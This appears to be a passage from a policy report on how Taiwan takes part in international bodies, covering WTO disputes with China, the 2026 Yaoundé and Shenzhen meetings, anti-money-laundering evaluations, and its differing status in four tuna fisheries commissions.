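Taiwan has made less use of its rights against China. In 2021 China stopped importing Taiwanese pineapples in March and wax apples and sugar apples in September, each time because it had found insect pests in shipments. Taiwan replied that China had not shown enough scientific evidence, which WTO rules on food safety and plant health require. It threatened a legal case, and in November it brought up the bans in the WTO committee that deals with those rules.

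A member that raises a concern in committee can ask another for its reasons in front of the other members, and the minutes record the question. Taiwan cannot question China in this way at the World Health Organization or the International Civil Aviation Organization. But a committee cannot rule on the dispute. In June 2023 China readmitted sugar apples from registered orchards in Taitung after appeals from the county government, run by the opposition Kuomintang. China evidently chose to deal with local politicians rather than with Taiwan's central government.

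Taiwan never turned the fruit complaint into a formal case, and neither side brought one against the other in their first two decades as members. Taipei had reason to hesitate, because Beijing could have answered a case about pineapples with a much larger one over Taiwan's bans on about 2,500 products from China. China's commerce ministry concluded in December 2023 that those bans broke WTO rules. Taiwan and China have equal rights to bring cases, but both may be better off not using them against each other.

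### Yaoundé: a member that could not get a visa

Taiwan withdrew from the WTO's March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, over travel documents that used the designation "Province of China." The ministerial conference is the WTO's highest decision-making body, and this was the first one Taiwan had declined to attend since 2001, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation* (2026).

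The fullest account is the *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026), from Taiwan's WTO delegation. The delegation first asked Cameroon's mission in Geneva for a meeting in November 2024, sixteen months before the conference, without success. Cameroon issued the registrations with the disputed wording on 21 February 2026. Taiwan's ambassador first met Cameroon's on 5 March, with help from the WTO's secretariat, and suggested several solutions used at earlier conferences. Taiwan set a deadline of 16 March in two formal letters. At the suggestion of the WTO's director-general, it waited until 18 March, then one more day.

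Taiwan's delegation withdrew on the morning of 20 March. At 7:18 that evening, Cameroon's mission emailed a document, dated the day before, that let the delegation stay for 30 days without visas. It misspelled several names and listed all ten men as women, except an ambassador whose title was "Dr." Taiwan judged that the document came too late and might not get its delegates across the border.

Cameroon does not seem to have published its own version, so it is hard to say whether the errors came from haste or something worse. The American government saw the incident as another attempt by Beijing to intimidate Taiwan, according to Table.Media's *WTO Ministerial Conference* (2026). In its earlier *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), Taiwan's delegation blamed Cameroon for putting its diplomatic policy ahead of its duties as host. The delegation argued that a host must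 give every member the visas and entry arrangements needed to take part equally, and warned that the same could happen to any member.

The argument is strong in principle, but the WTO had no quick way to apply it. The secretariat could arrange a meeting and the director-general could ask for patience, but Cameroon's officials controlled the border. A dispute panel takes years, so it could not help a delegation due to fly within the week.

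A member that cannot attend a WTO meeting also loses its power to block decisions there, because the WTO treats a decision as made by consensus if no member *present* formally objects. This may not have mattered much in Yaoundé. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) reports in *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* (2026) that the conference produced a joint declaration on an investment agreement and left key issues for further consultation. Taiwan could rejoin those talks through its mission in Geneva.

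Taiwanese politicians disagreed about whether to withdraw. In August a Kuomintang legislator, Ma Wen-chun, suggested that the absence could hurt Taiwan's trade interests. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, conceded that the case deserved review and said that in future Taiwan should take part while protesting (周, 2026, *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議 林佳龍：未來要在「抗議中參與」*). His new position seems wiser. Protesting at the meeting would have put Taiwan's objection on record and kept its say in the decisions, although its delegates would have risked being turned back at the airport.

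Hosts can do the same at other kinds of meeting. In June, Taipei said that Kenya, under pressure from China, had revoked Taiwanese scientists' visas at the last minute and barred them from an ocean conference (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya*, 2026). Kenya is a member of NAAIMES, the network of AI testing institutes.

### Shenzhen: China as host

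China hosted the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, and Taiwan attended even though relations were far worse than when China last hosted, in 2014. Reuters reported before the meeting that Beijing refuses to speak to President Lai Ching-te, whom it calls a separatist, and that the Chinese military operates around Taiwan every day (*Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*, 2026).

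Taiwan had some leverage at the start. At APEC's 2024 gathering in Peru, China sought to host the 2026 meetings, and the first question Taiwanese officials took up with the Chinese was whether Taipei would agree, according to 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026). The Taiwanese officials wanted equal treatment as a full member and safety for their delegates while entering, leaving and working in China. Taiwan has no office there, so they planned everything from Taipei.

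Taiwan and China held 17 rounds of talks, according to an unnamed Taiwanese official quoted in Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). The talks were unusual because Beijing has otherwise cut off official dialogue. More than 400 representatives from over 25 Taiwanese ministries and agencies went to China for APEC meetings during the year.

China treated Taiwan's ministers differently from one APEC meeting to the next. In September the labor minister, Hung Sun-han, flew to Nanjing for a meeting on human resources, the first ministerial-level visit to China under Lai (The Straits Times, *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event*, 2026). Hung said that Taiwan had the same rights there as other members (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). The same month, China kept the economics minister,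 Kung Ming-hsin, out of a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, for what it called political reasons. This went further than the 1991 restrictions, which the Taipei Times describes as applying to foreign ministers and their deputies. Kung was also preparing Taiwan's controls on AI chip exports to China, which may have contributed to his exclusion.

China sent Taiwan's invitation to the summit by email. Taipei had wanted a Chinese official to deliver it, as one did in 2014. *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議* (謝, 2026) reported that Lin protested at once but said Taiwan would not give up its right to attend. Taiwan had fared worse in 2001, when China first hosted the summit, in Shanghai. China notified it by anonymous fax and rejected its chosen envoy, and Taiwan stayed away, according to *洪浦釗觀點》中國APEC穿小鞋 台灣會員事實不變* (洪, 2026), an opinion column that urged the government to attend this time.

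Beijing denied treating Taiwan differently. Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office, said Taiwan could take part as long as it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times, *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle*, 2026). Taipei does not accept that its attendance depends on the one-China principle. Lai said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis". His government had asked Beijing to guarantee this in writing (AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026).

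Lai's envoy was Stan Shih, the 81-year-old founder of the computer maker Acer. *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Shih sat among the 21 members that adopted the summit's documents. The scholars it mentions worried that the great powers could still settle matters that affect Taiwan without including it, which a seat at APEC cannot prevent.

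The 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen helps separate the effect of membership from that of cross-strait relations, which Taiwan's years at the World Health Assembly do not. In May 2026 China had Taiwan's request to observe the Assembly rejected, and six months later Chinese officials received Taiwan's delegates in Shenzhen. A thaw cannot explain the difference, because the government in Taipei was the same and relations were equally bad, but membership probably can. China could exclude an observer by withholding its consent, whereas to exclude a member it would have had to break APEC's rules in front of 19 other economies at its own summit. China may also have wanted a smooth event for its own reasons, but those reasons included the other members' expectation that all 21 would attend.

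### APEC's work on AI

Taiwan also belongs to APEC's AI program for 2026 to 2030, which the leaders adopted in South Korea in 2025 (APEC, 2025). The program encourages members to review how ready their economies are for AI, share policies, train workers, and invest in data centers and power. The reviews are voluntary, and two APEC working groups will jointly check progress each year.

In July 2026 Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, led a delegation to the APEC digital and AI ministers' meeting in Chengdu. She had represented Taiwan at the Pax Silica summit a month earlier. In Chengdu she shared Taiwan's experience and called for closer regional cooperation, according to 中央社's *數發部出席APEC數位及AI部長會議 盼深化區域合作* (2026). Through APEC, Taiwan could discuss AI with Chinese officials in China, which no AI safety body has yet made possible.

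The content was fairly thin. The ministers' statement (APEC, 2026) mentions data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI, and encourages members to share best practices on security and technical standards. The next day a separate forum produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which promises further policy dialogues in the digital economy group. None of these texts mentions testing advanced models, reporting serious incidents or tracking chips. The leaders acknowledged that members approach AI policy differently, and a forum that includes both the United States and China would struggle to agree on much more.

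### Information, standards and compliance

The WTO is better than APEC for information sharing because its members must send notifications, which Taiwan receives by right. APEC gives Taiwan regular contact with officials from China and elsewhere, including on health, but each member decides what to share. Attendance by 400 people is evidence of access but does not show what they learned.

Neither body writes many technical standards. At the WTO, Taiwan can indirectly influence other members' technical regulations by commenting on drafts. In APEC, it can propose projects and help draft statements on equal terms, but the Chengdu text only encourages members to share best practices on standards. Showing that Taiwan has more influence there would require evidence of Taiwanese wording or methods in an APEC document.

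The WTO also has much stronger compliance checks than APEC, whose AI program relies on members' own reports. The WTO's secretariat and members review each member's trade policy every few years, including Taiwan's, but do not grade it. Panels can find a member in breach, as one did with India, though nobody can now force a losing member to comply if it is determined not to.

APEC did once produce a stricter, optional scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which approved outside bodies certify that companies protect personal data when they send it abroad. Taiwan joined in 2018, but China has not. In 2022 Taiwan, under the name it already used in APEC, Chinese Taipei, joined the United States, Japan and four other participants in setting up a separate forum to open the scheme to places outside APEC.

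## Money laundering: peer review of jurisdictions rather than states

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The organizations that fight it have a practical reason to include every place with banks, because criminals can move money through whichever has the weakest rules. They therefore review "jurisdictions", a word that covers states and any other territory with its own financial laws. Taiwan goes through the same review as its neighbors and receives grades, which the WTO's trade policy reviews do not give.

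### Taiwan's place in the three organizations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the standards, 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and nine regional bodies help apply them. FATF and these bodies together cover more than 200 jurisdictions, according to *參加 2025 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告* (蘇, 葉 and colleagues, 2025), the Taiwanese delegation's report on the 2025 meeting of the largest regional body, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG). Another organization, the Egmont Group, links financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, analyze them and pass the results to investigators.

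Taiwan joined two of the three early. It was a founding member of the Asia/Pacific Group in February 1997, according to 魏, 李 and colleagues (2022). In *出席艾格蒙聯盟第十屆年會出國報告*, 葉, 汪 and 詹 (2002) recorded that Taiwan's intelligence unit, part of the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau, joined the Egmont Group at a meeting in Buenos Aires in 1998, when the group had 48 members.

Taiwan is not a member of FATF. Its contested statehood cannot be the only obstacle, since Hong Kong is a member in its own name. FATF decides by consensus and China is a member, so Taiwan could hardly join against Beijing's wishes.

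Taiwan instead has partial access to FATF through its membership of the Asia/Pacific Group. The group is an associate member of FATF with direct access to its policymaking, the Taipei Times reported, and the group's members can attend FATF meetings as part of its delegation. They also train alongside FATF's members. In March 2024 a Taiwanese prosecutor spent five days in Hong Kong on a course that FATF, the Asia/Pacific Group and the Hong Kong authorities ran for future assessors (黃, 2024, *出席「2024年防制洗錢金融行動組織及亞太防制洗錢組織共同評鑑員訓練會議」*).

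China took up its membership of the Asia/Pacific Group in 2009, twelve years after Taiwan. Taiwan remained a full member, and the group's documents have called it "Chinese Taipei" since then. FATF's *Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG)*, a calendar of coming evaluations, uses that name, but lists "Hong Kong, China" and "Macao, China" with a comma that makes Beijing's sovereignty explicit. The Egmont Group writes "Taiwan". This may be because its members are intelligence units rather than governments, and because China's unit had still not joined when FATF evaluated China in 2019.

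### How a mutual evaluation works

In a mutual evaluation, experts from other members grade a jurisdiction's laws and how well it enforces them. The government first answers a long questionnaire on how its laws meet each of the 40 recommendations. The assessors read the laws, send questions and then visit.

Nine assessors came to Taiwan for two weeks in November 2018. They saw ten financial institutions, including Mega Bank and the post office's savings arm, as well as three accounting firms and two law firms, according to Ku and Kao (2018) in *APG draft anti-money laundering report on Taiwan expected Friday*. The cabinet's Anti-Money Laundering Office reported 90 interviews in *Preliminary Results of the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering Third Round Mutual Evaluation*. The assessors met Taiwanese officials again in 2019 to go through the draft report goal by goal.

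FATF's *Chinese Taipei's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) explains the report's two sets of grades. Technical compliance covers the law as written, and assessors grade it for each recommendation as "compliant", "largely compliant", "partially compliant" or "non-compliant". Effectiveness covers results, and assessors rate it for eleven goals, such as international cooperation, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

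The other members can then challenge the draft, first in a committee and later in the full annual meeting, but they can change a grade only by consensus. In 2025 nine delegations wanted to raise the Maldives' grade for understanding its own risks, which was low in the draft, to moderate. Nobody objected, and the grade went up. Eight delegations also wanted to raise its grade for precautions by banks and other businesses, but three others disagreed and it stayed low. The consensus rule probably gives a contested jurisdiction some protection, because a hostile member could block an upgrade but could not easily push a grade below the assessors' draft.

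Jurisdictions with good enough grades go into "regular follow-up", the best outcome, and must report back every two years. Those with worse grades go into "enhanced follow-up" and report more often. Under the procedures used until 2025, a jurisdiction went straight into the fastest version of enhanced follow-up if nine or more of its eleven effectiveness grades were low or moderate. Both jurisdictions that the group evaluated in 2025, the Maldives and the Pacific island of Niue, went into this version.

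### Taiwan's results since 2001

Taiwan's first evaluation was in 2001. The second, in 2007, went badly. APG's *Third Year Detailed Progress Report* (2011) notes that Taiwan was partially compliant or non-compliant on 11 of the 16 most important recommendations. The reviewers found progress by 2011 and advised keeping Taiwan on regular follow-up, but Taiwan spent some of the time between its second and third evaluations on the enhanced list. APG took Taiwan off its watchlist in July 2017.

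By then Taiwan had rewritten much of its money laundering law. In 2016 it passed an act against terrorist financing and broadly revised its Money Laundering Control Act. The revision, which took effect in June 2017, required accountants and lawyers, as well as financial firms, to report suspicious transactions. In 2018 Taiwan extended the Money Laundering Control Act to businesses that deal in cryptocurrencies and other virtual assets.

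Taiwan did much better in its third evaluation, which the Asia/Pacific Group adopted in 2019. It received "substantial" for seven of the eleven effectiveness goals, Taiwan News reported. The group moved it to regular follow-up, alongside Hong Kong, Macau, Indonesia and the Cook Islands, according to Taiwan Business TOPICS's *Enhanced Anti-Money Laundering Controls Pay Off For Taiwan* (2020). China, whose evaluation appeared the same year, was not in that category. The 2007 and 2019 results are not strictly comparable, because FATF introduced effectiveness grades only in 2013.

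Taiwan has remained in regular follow-up since. The Anti-Money Laundering Office's *Taiwan maintains excellent ratings on money laundering prevention* reported that members unanimously endorsed the 2023 follow-up report. According to FATF's calendar, assessors will return in November 2030 and the members will discuss their report in July 2031. These dates could slip because the members have agreed in principle to extend the round to 2033.

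### Why a bad grade is expensive

FATF publishes lists of jurisdictions with serious weaknesses in their controls against money laundering. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere respond to the lists by checking customers from those jurisdictions more closely or refusing their business. In October 2025 it listed North Korea, Iran and Myanmar as the worst cases. None is a FATF member, so staying outside FATF does not protect a jurisdiction from being listed.

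蘇佩鈺, the prosecutor who led Taiwan's delegation in 2025, explained in training slides for compliance staff at securities firms that a bad result would make cross-border payments more expensive, deter foreign investors, make it hard for Taiwanese banks to open branches abroad, and subject Taiwanese companies to heavy scrutiny. Small places are even more exposed. When members debated Niue's report, the Cook Islands raised the effect on correspondent banking, which lets a small bank make foreign payments through a larger one. Niue's residents do nearly all their banking through one bank in New Zealand.

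This pressure works on Taiwan without anyone deciding its status, because a bank in Frankfurt can charge more for a risky transfer whether or not Germany recognizes the government of the place involved. Foreign regulators also act independently of FATF. In August 2016 New York's financial regulator fined Mega Bank $180 million for breaking American money-laundering rules. The fine came four months before Taiwan's legislature passed the revised act, so the coming evaluation was not the only reason for the reform.

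Taiwan News suggested that the 2019 result might improve Taiwan's chances of joining other international organizations. There has been little sign of this. The World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization were as closed to Taiwan after 2019 as before.

### Enforcement or preparation for the examiners?

In March 2017 the government set up the Anti-Money Laundering Office to coordinate preparations for Taiwan's evaluation. Later that year Lai Ching-te, then premier, told the cabinet that Taiwan had to pass, Focus Taiwan reported. In February 2018 officials from seven jurisdictions awaiting evaluation met in Brunei and practiced answering questions on international cooperation, according to *出席「亞太防制洗錢組織(APG)相互評鑑前會議」* (段, 劉 and colleagues, 2018).

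The Asia/Pacific Group organizes much of this preparation itself. In the current round it has added early visits to help governments get ready, such as the one to the Philippines that APG (2026) described. Preparation can be useful, since it may show a ministry which questions it can't yet answer. But FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told the 2025 meeting that experts and officials must not concentrate only on passing, and that evaluations should lead to real change at home.

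Some of Taiwan's changes lasted. The Anti-Money Laundering Office still exists, seven years after the visit it was created for. In 2024 Taiwan revised 22 of the 31 articles in its money laundering act, partly to correct weaknesses the assessors had found. The revision widened the definition of laundering and allowed repeated fines for lawyers, accountants and other non-financial businesses that break the rules. Taiwan made these revisions after it already had a good grade, which suggests that it cared about more than the visit. But it still has to report every two years and will be examined again, so the changes do not prove that it would have acted without the group.

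Laws are also easier to improve than results. Taiwan's 2024 national risk assessment still rated the threat from fraud, drug trafficking, underground banking and seven other types of crime as "very high", and put domestic banks and virtual-asset businesses among the sectors most open to abuse. A place can face a serious threat and respond to it well, so this does not contradict the 2019 grades. But the grades do not measure how much dirty money passes through Taiwan, so nobody can infer from them that the amount has fallen.

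The grades are also dated. Follow-up reports can change the technical grades, as APG explains on its website, but the effectiveness grades can change only at the next full evaluation. Taiwan's seven "substantial" grades for effectiveness are based on what a team of nine found in November 2018, and no new team is due to check them until 2030. Anyone using them as evidence of enforcement today has to assume that little has deteriorated since.

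### Information, standards and compliance

Egmont gives Taiwan a direct channel for sharing information. Members use its encrypted network to ask one another about particular cases, such as who owns an account or where a payment went next. According to the Egmont Group (2026), which recently took over running the network, it connects 182 units. Taiwan's unit can write to any of them without going through Washington or Beijing. Taiwan's unit won the group's award for the best case in 2026, according to Egmont's website. The award is better evidence of useful work than a record of attendance, though it does not show how many requests Taiwan sends or how quickly others answer.

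Taiwan lost its place in Interpol, the international police organization, in 1984, when China joined. It has no direct access to Interpol's communications network or to databases such as the one for stolen passports. Taiwanese police have to ask friendly forces abroad to search the databases or pass on alerts, which takes longer and depends on those forces' goodwill. Interpol treats Beijing as the representative of all China, including Taiwan. Egmont can avoid the question of who represents Taiwan because it admits units that do a particular job, while Interpol admits countries, which has also been an obstacle for Kosovo.

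The separation is incomplete. An Interpol official spoke about laundering through virtual assets at the Asia/Pacific Group's 2025 meeting in Tokyo, where Taiwan's delegation included two police officers. Egmont Group's *Vice Chair Highlights Central Role of FIUs at the International Conference*, an account of an event in Taipei, promotes a handbook on international cooperation that Egmont wrote with Interpol and others. Taiwanese officials can therefore learn about Interpol's methods through these groups, but they cannot search its records.

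Taiwan has less influence on the technical standards than on how the regional group applies them. It can comment on FATF's recommendations through the Asia/Pacific Group, but it has no say of its own when FATF's members adopt them, and there is no clear example of Taiwanese wording in the text. By 2025 Taiwan had 22 trained assessors, against a target of eight people to contribute to the new round, and only Macau had a higher ratio of assessors to target. In 2023 members re-elected Taiwan to represent North Asia, which includes China, on the group's governance committee, according to 行政院洗錢防制辦公室, the Anti-Money Laundering Office. Macau holds the seat for 2025–26.

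Unlike the health and aviation invitations, the Asia/Pacific Group's reviews give Taiwan an outside grade for compliance, based on interviews held there. The reviews continued when relations with Beijing changed. Taiwan did poorly in 2007, before the thaw that brought it into the World Health Assembly, and well in 2019, three years after that invitation ended. In 2023 the group, which included China, unanimously endorsed Taiwan's follow-up report, even though Beijing had no official dialogue with Taipei.

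## Tuna fisheries: the same fleet under different formats

Regional fisheries commissions set catch limits and fishing rules for the high seas, the waters outside any country's jurisdiction. Taiwan's tuna boats work in the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Oceans, so its government deals with several commissions, which give it different statuses. Comparing these statuses is the closest thing to a natural experiment on participation formats, because in any given year the government and its relations with Beijing are the same in every ocean. But the fish and markets differ, which limits what the comparison can prove.

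### Why the commissions needed Taiwan

Gullett (2009), in *Fishing industry*, describes Taiwan's distant-water fleet as one of the largest in the world, with more vessels in some oceans than Japan, South Korea, Spain or the United States. Many of its vessels are longliners, which catch tuna on long lines of baited hooks. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT, 2004) allowed Taiwan 98 longliners in a plan for bigeye tuna, compared with 45 for China and 8 for the Philippines.

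A fisheries agreement binds only the governments that join it, and boats from elsewhere mostly remain free to fish on the high seas. If the commissions had left Taiwan out, its fleet could have caught the fish that others had agreed to leave. Some Taiwanese owners registered their boats under foreign flags. An early ICCAT resolution mentioned efforts to bring Taiwanese-built longliners onto Taiwan's own register, and warned that others under construction in Taiwan's shipyards might well fish illegally. Moving boats onto the register would help only if Taipei then had to enforce the commission's rules on them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that the size and range of Taiwan's fishing industry had given Taiwan the leverage to take part.

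### The fishing entity clause

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate across the high seas or between the high seas and national waters. Under Article 1.3, it also applies, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". According to Gullett, this was the first binding agreement to use the term "fishing entities", and governments generally accept that it means only Taiwan, despite the plural. The term describes control over a fleet, much as the WTO's "customs territory" describes control over trade policy.

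Taiwan could not sign the 1995 agreement, but the clause gave regional commissions wording they could copy. Taiwan's Ministry of Agriculture says Taiwan has negotiated as a fishing entity since 1997. The ministry lists memberships in the southern bluefin tuna commission's extended body (2002) and in commissions for the western and central Pacific (2004), eastern Pacific (2010), South Pacific (2012) and North Pacific (2015). In 2019 Taiwan also joined an agreement for the southern Indian Ocean.

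Taiwan joined tuna commissions in 2002 and 2004, under a president from the Democratic Progressive Party, and in 2019, after Beijing had cut off official dialogue. Unlike the health and aviation invitations, these dates do not follow relations with Beijing. The age of each treaty is a better guide to Taiwan's status, since it generally has decision rights where governments wrote or rewrote the treaty after 1995 and lacks them in the older Atlantic and Indian Ocean commissions. The southern bluefin commission is an exception because its members found a way around their treaty.

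### Western and Central Pacific: a member by annex

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) provided for Taiwan from the start. Taiwan took part in the conference that adopted the founding convention in Honolulu in September 2000, but it did not sign the convention. Under WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), a separate one-page document of the same date, the conference invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to participate, and Taiwan declared its intent to accept the convention's rules. Only Taiwan's representative and the conference chairman were to sign the arrangement, so no other government had to sign an agreement with Taipei.

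Annex I of the convention sets out a fishing entity's rights and duties (WCPFC, 2000). The entity agrees to the rules by sending a written instrument to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty documents. It then takes part in the commission's work, "including decision-making", and has the same obligations as the states. The convention's references to commission members include fishing entities, so Taiwan can propose amendments. Amendments need consensus to pass, but only ratifications by the contracting parties count toward bringing them into force. A final clause limits the annex to the purposes of the convention and so serves as a without-prejudice clause.

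If Taiwan and another member cannot settle a dispute, either can demand binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, without the other's consent. Many treaties would require that consent.

Under the same convention, territories such as Guam, New Caledonia and Tokelau may attend and speak, but only with authorization from the state responsible for their foreign affairs. Taiwan needs no authorization from Beijing, even though China is also a member. At one early session, WCPFC listed Taiwan as a member while the United States, Taiwan's most important supporter, was still a cooperating non-member with a smaller role in decisions.

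### Southern bluefin tuna: the Extended Commission

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) dates from 1994, and only states could join its founding convention. In 2001 the members passed a resolution creating a second body, the Extended Commission, which fishing entities could join through an exchange of letters. This avoided amending the convention, which would have required every party to ratify a change made for Taiwan. Taiwan joined the Extended Commission in 2002 as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan".

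The Extended Commission sets the total catch and divides it among its members, and Taiwan's vote there is equal to any other member's. It then reports its decisions to the original Commission, where Taiwan is only an observer. Those decisions become the Commission's own at the end of its session unless the Commission decides otherwise. The states can still formally overrule the Extended Commission, but doing so against Taiwan would mean overturning what they had just agreed to there.

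Taiwan also helps to write the enforcement rules and penalties it could face. Taiwan Today reported that the agenda for a meeting on the 2025 catch included changes to the compliance rules and to the corrective measures for members. China does not belong to the CCSBT, which probably made the arrangement easier to agree on. In an organization that includes China, Beijing could object to both the resolution and the exchange of letters.

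### Atlantic: a cooperating non-member

Taiwan has been a cooperating non-member of ICCAT since 1999. It attends and speaks but has no vote. ICCAT calls it "Chinese Taipei" and sets catch limits for it as it does for members. Its South Atlantic swordfish plan gave Taiwan 459 tonnes for 2010 and China 263.

The difference in status between China and Taiwan once appeared in the wording of their catch limits. For 2002, ICCAT (2001) decided that China "shall limit" its bigeye catch to 4,000 tonnes, but that the commission would "request" Taiwan to keep to 16,500 tonnes.

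Members agreed in 2019 to give Taiwan much more. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol to amend the International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (2023) contains a new annex under which a fishing entity could take part in decisions and have most of a member's rights, but could not chair the commission or sit on its Council. Taiwan would send its commitment to ICCAT's executive secretary, while states deposit theirs with the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), presumably so that a UN agency would not have to accept a document from Taipei. Arbitration would need both sides' agreement, as it would in disputes between states.

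The annex applies only to a fishing entity that had cooperating status by 10 July 2013. A draft resolution accompanying it, ICCAT (2019), specified that this meant only Taiwan. Closing the category probably reassured governments worried about who might use it next.

None of this is in force. The protocol needs acceptance by three-quarters of the contracting parties, or 42 of the 56 that ICCAT counted in 2026. By the middle of that year ICCAT listed ten acceptances, including three from new members that it counts automatically. The delay may have nothing to do with Taiwan, because the protocol also extends ICCAT's powers to sharks and rays, and many governments are slow to ratify anything. In ICCAT's *BBNJ Agreement* (2025), the commission's chair complained that 25 ICCAT participants had already ratified a newer treaty on marine biodiversity. Taiwan said in ICCAT's *Statement of Chinese Taipei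 on the Convention Amendment* (2019) that it hoped for entry into force "in the earliest possible time", but it can do nothing to speed up the process.

### Indian Ocean: an invited expert

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) is the only tuna commission set up under the FAO's constitution, according to ISSF's *Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC)*. It funds itself and runs its own affairs, but because it is linked to a UN agency, it follows the practice based on Resolution 2758. IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026) lists 29 members and two cooperating non-members (Liberia and Panama), and Taiwan is in neither group.

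Taiwan is not an observer either. IOTC's website lists North Korea, Greenpeace and the company New England Seafood among its approved observers, but puts Taiwan under a separate heading, "Invited experts". IOTC's *Report of the 23rd Session of the Compliance Committee* (2026) uses the name "Taiwan, Province of China", the same wording that led Taipei to withdraw from the WTO's conference in Cameroon. Taipei evidently tolerates the name here to keep some access to a fishery its boats depend on.

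Taiwan's experts still supply data. IOTC's *Taiwan National Report to the Scientific Committee* (2025) follows the commission's deadlines, which require provisional longline figures by 30 June of the following year and final figures by 30 December. The commission filed the report as an information paper. In May 2026 members agreed that such papers should serve only as background and that nobody should present them at meetings. If the scientific committee applies this rule strictly, Taiwan's experts could lose the chance to present their report on one of the Indian Ocean's larger fleets.

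In 2022, China and the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) disagreed over whether Taiwan's yellowfin catch should have a separate limit. SeafoodSource's *China protests IOTC yellowfin tuna allocation limits for 2022* reported that the commission had set China's limit at 10,557 tonnes, including Taiwan's catch. China's representative expected over 15,300 tonnes, with 4,641 for the mainland and 10,688 for Taiwan, because the commission had long calculated the two separately. Japan agreed. The secretariat answered that the rules required one limit for each member or cooperating non-member, and Taiwan was neither. The combined limit was lower than the 11,057 tonnes that Taiwan's longliners alone had received in 2021. Beijing maintained that Taiwan is a province of China but argued for separate accounting, which would have allowed both fleets to catch more.

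Some members have long wanted to reform the commission. A performance review in 2009 recommended revising or replacing the founding agreement to allow "the full participation of all fishing players", and IOTC (2015) still listed this as pending. In 2016 the commission asked a committee whether to leave the FAO. According to IOTC (2018), only some delegations had a mandate to recommend an answer when the committee met two years later.

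### The four arrangements compared

| | WCPFC | CCSBT | ICCAT | IOTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's designation | Chinese Taipei | Fishing Entity of Taiwan | Chinese Taipei | Taiwan, Province of China |
| Status | Member as a fishing entity | Member of the Extended Commission | Cooperating non-member | Invited expert |
| Speaking and decisions | Speaks and joins decisions | Speaks and has an equal vote | Speaks, no vote | Attends as an expert, no vote |
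| Data duties | Same as states | Same as states | Reports under ICCAT's rules | Reports to the members' deadlines |
| Catch limits | Helps to decide them | Helps to decide its own share | Others decide its limit | Others decide; in dispute in 2022 |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration if either side asks | Convention's procedure is for states | No procedure until the protocol is in force | No procedure open to Taiwan |

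### ICCAT's 2005 decision

ICCAT, where Taiwan had no vote, took the toughest action against Taiwan of any of these commissions. In 2004 it formally identified Taiwan as a problem because of excessive bigeye catches and "laundering" (disguising which boat caught a fish, or where). A year later, ICCAT (2005) found that Taiwan had done too little about these problems and still could not control its large longliners.

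ICCAT cut Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 by about 69%, from 14,900 tonnes (Lee 2007, *On the conservation and management of Highly Migratory Species*) to 4,600 tonnes. Sixty boats fishing for albacore, another tuna, could land up to 1,300 tonnes of bigeye between them if it was caught by accident. Another 15 boats could fish for bigeye directly, with 220 tonnes each. Taiwan's other large vessels lost their authorization to fish in the Atlantic.

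The 15 bigeye boats had to carry an observer at all times and report their catch to Taipei daily. They could not transfer fish to other ships at sea. Every three months they had to call at Cape Town or Las Palmas, where Taiwanese officials would inspect them jointly with South African or Spanish officials, whose governments did not recognize Taiwan's.

Taiwan had already promised to scrap 120 large vessels, and ICCAT raised this to 160 by the end of 2006. It also told Taiwan to investigate three years of alleged laundering and to identify foreign-flagged boats owned by Taiwanese businesses. If Taiwan failed, members would decide on trade restrictions at their next annual meeting.

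Taiwan reduced its bigeye fishing and tightened its control of the fleet. ICCAT ordered it to scrap 160 ships, but the number actually scrapped may differ. ICCAT did not impose the trade restrictions, and it later raised Taiwan's limit again.

Taiwan's status may have made the decision easier to impose. A contracting party can avoid being bound by an ICCAT recommendation by formally objecting to it, a right Taiwan would gain only under the 2019 protocol. But a state that objected in 2005 would still have faced the threat to its exports, which probably persuaded Taipei. Taiwan's format was the same before and after the decision, so format cannot explain the change in its behavior.

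### The EU's warning, 2015 to 2019

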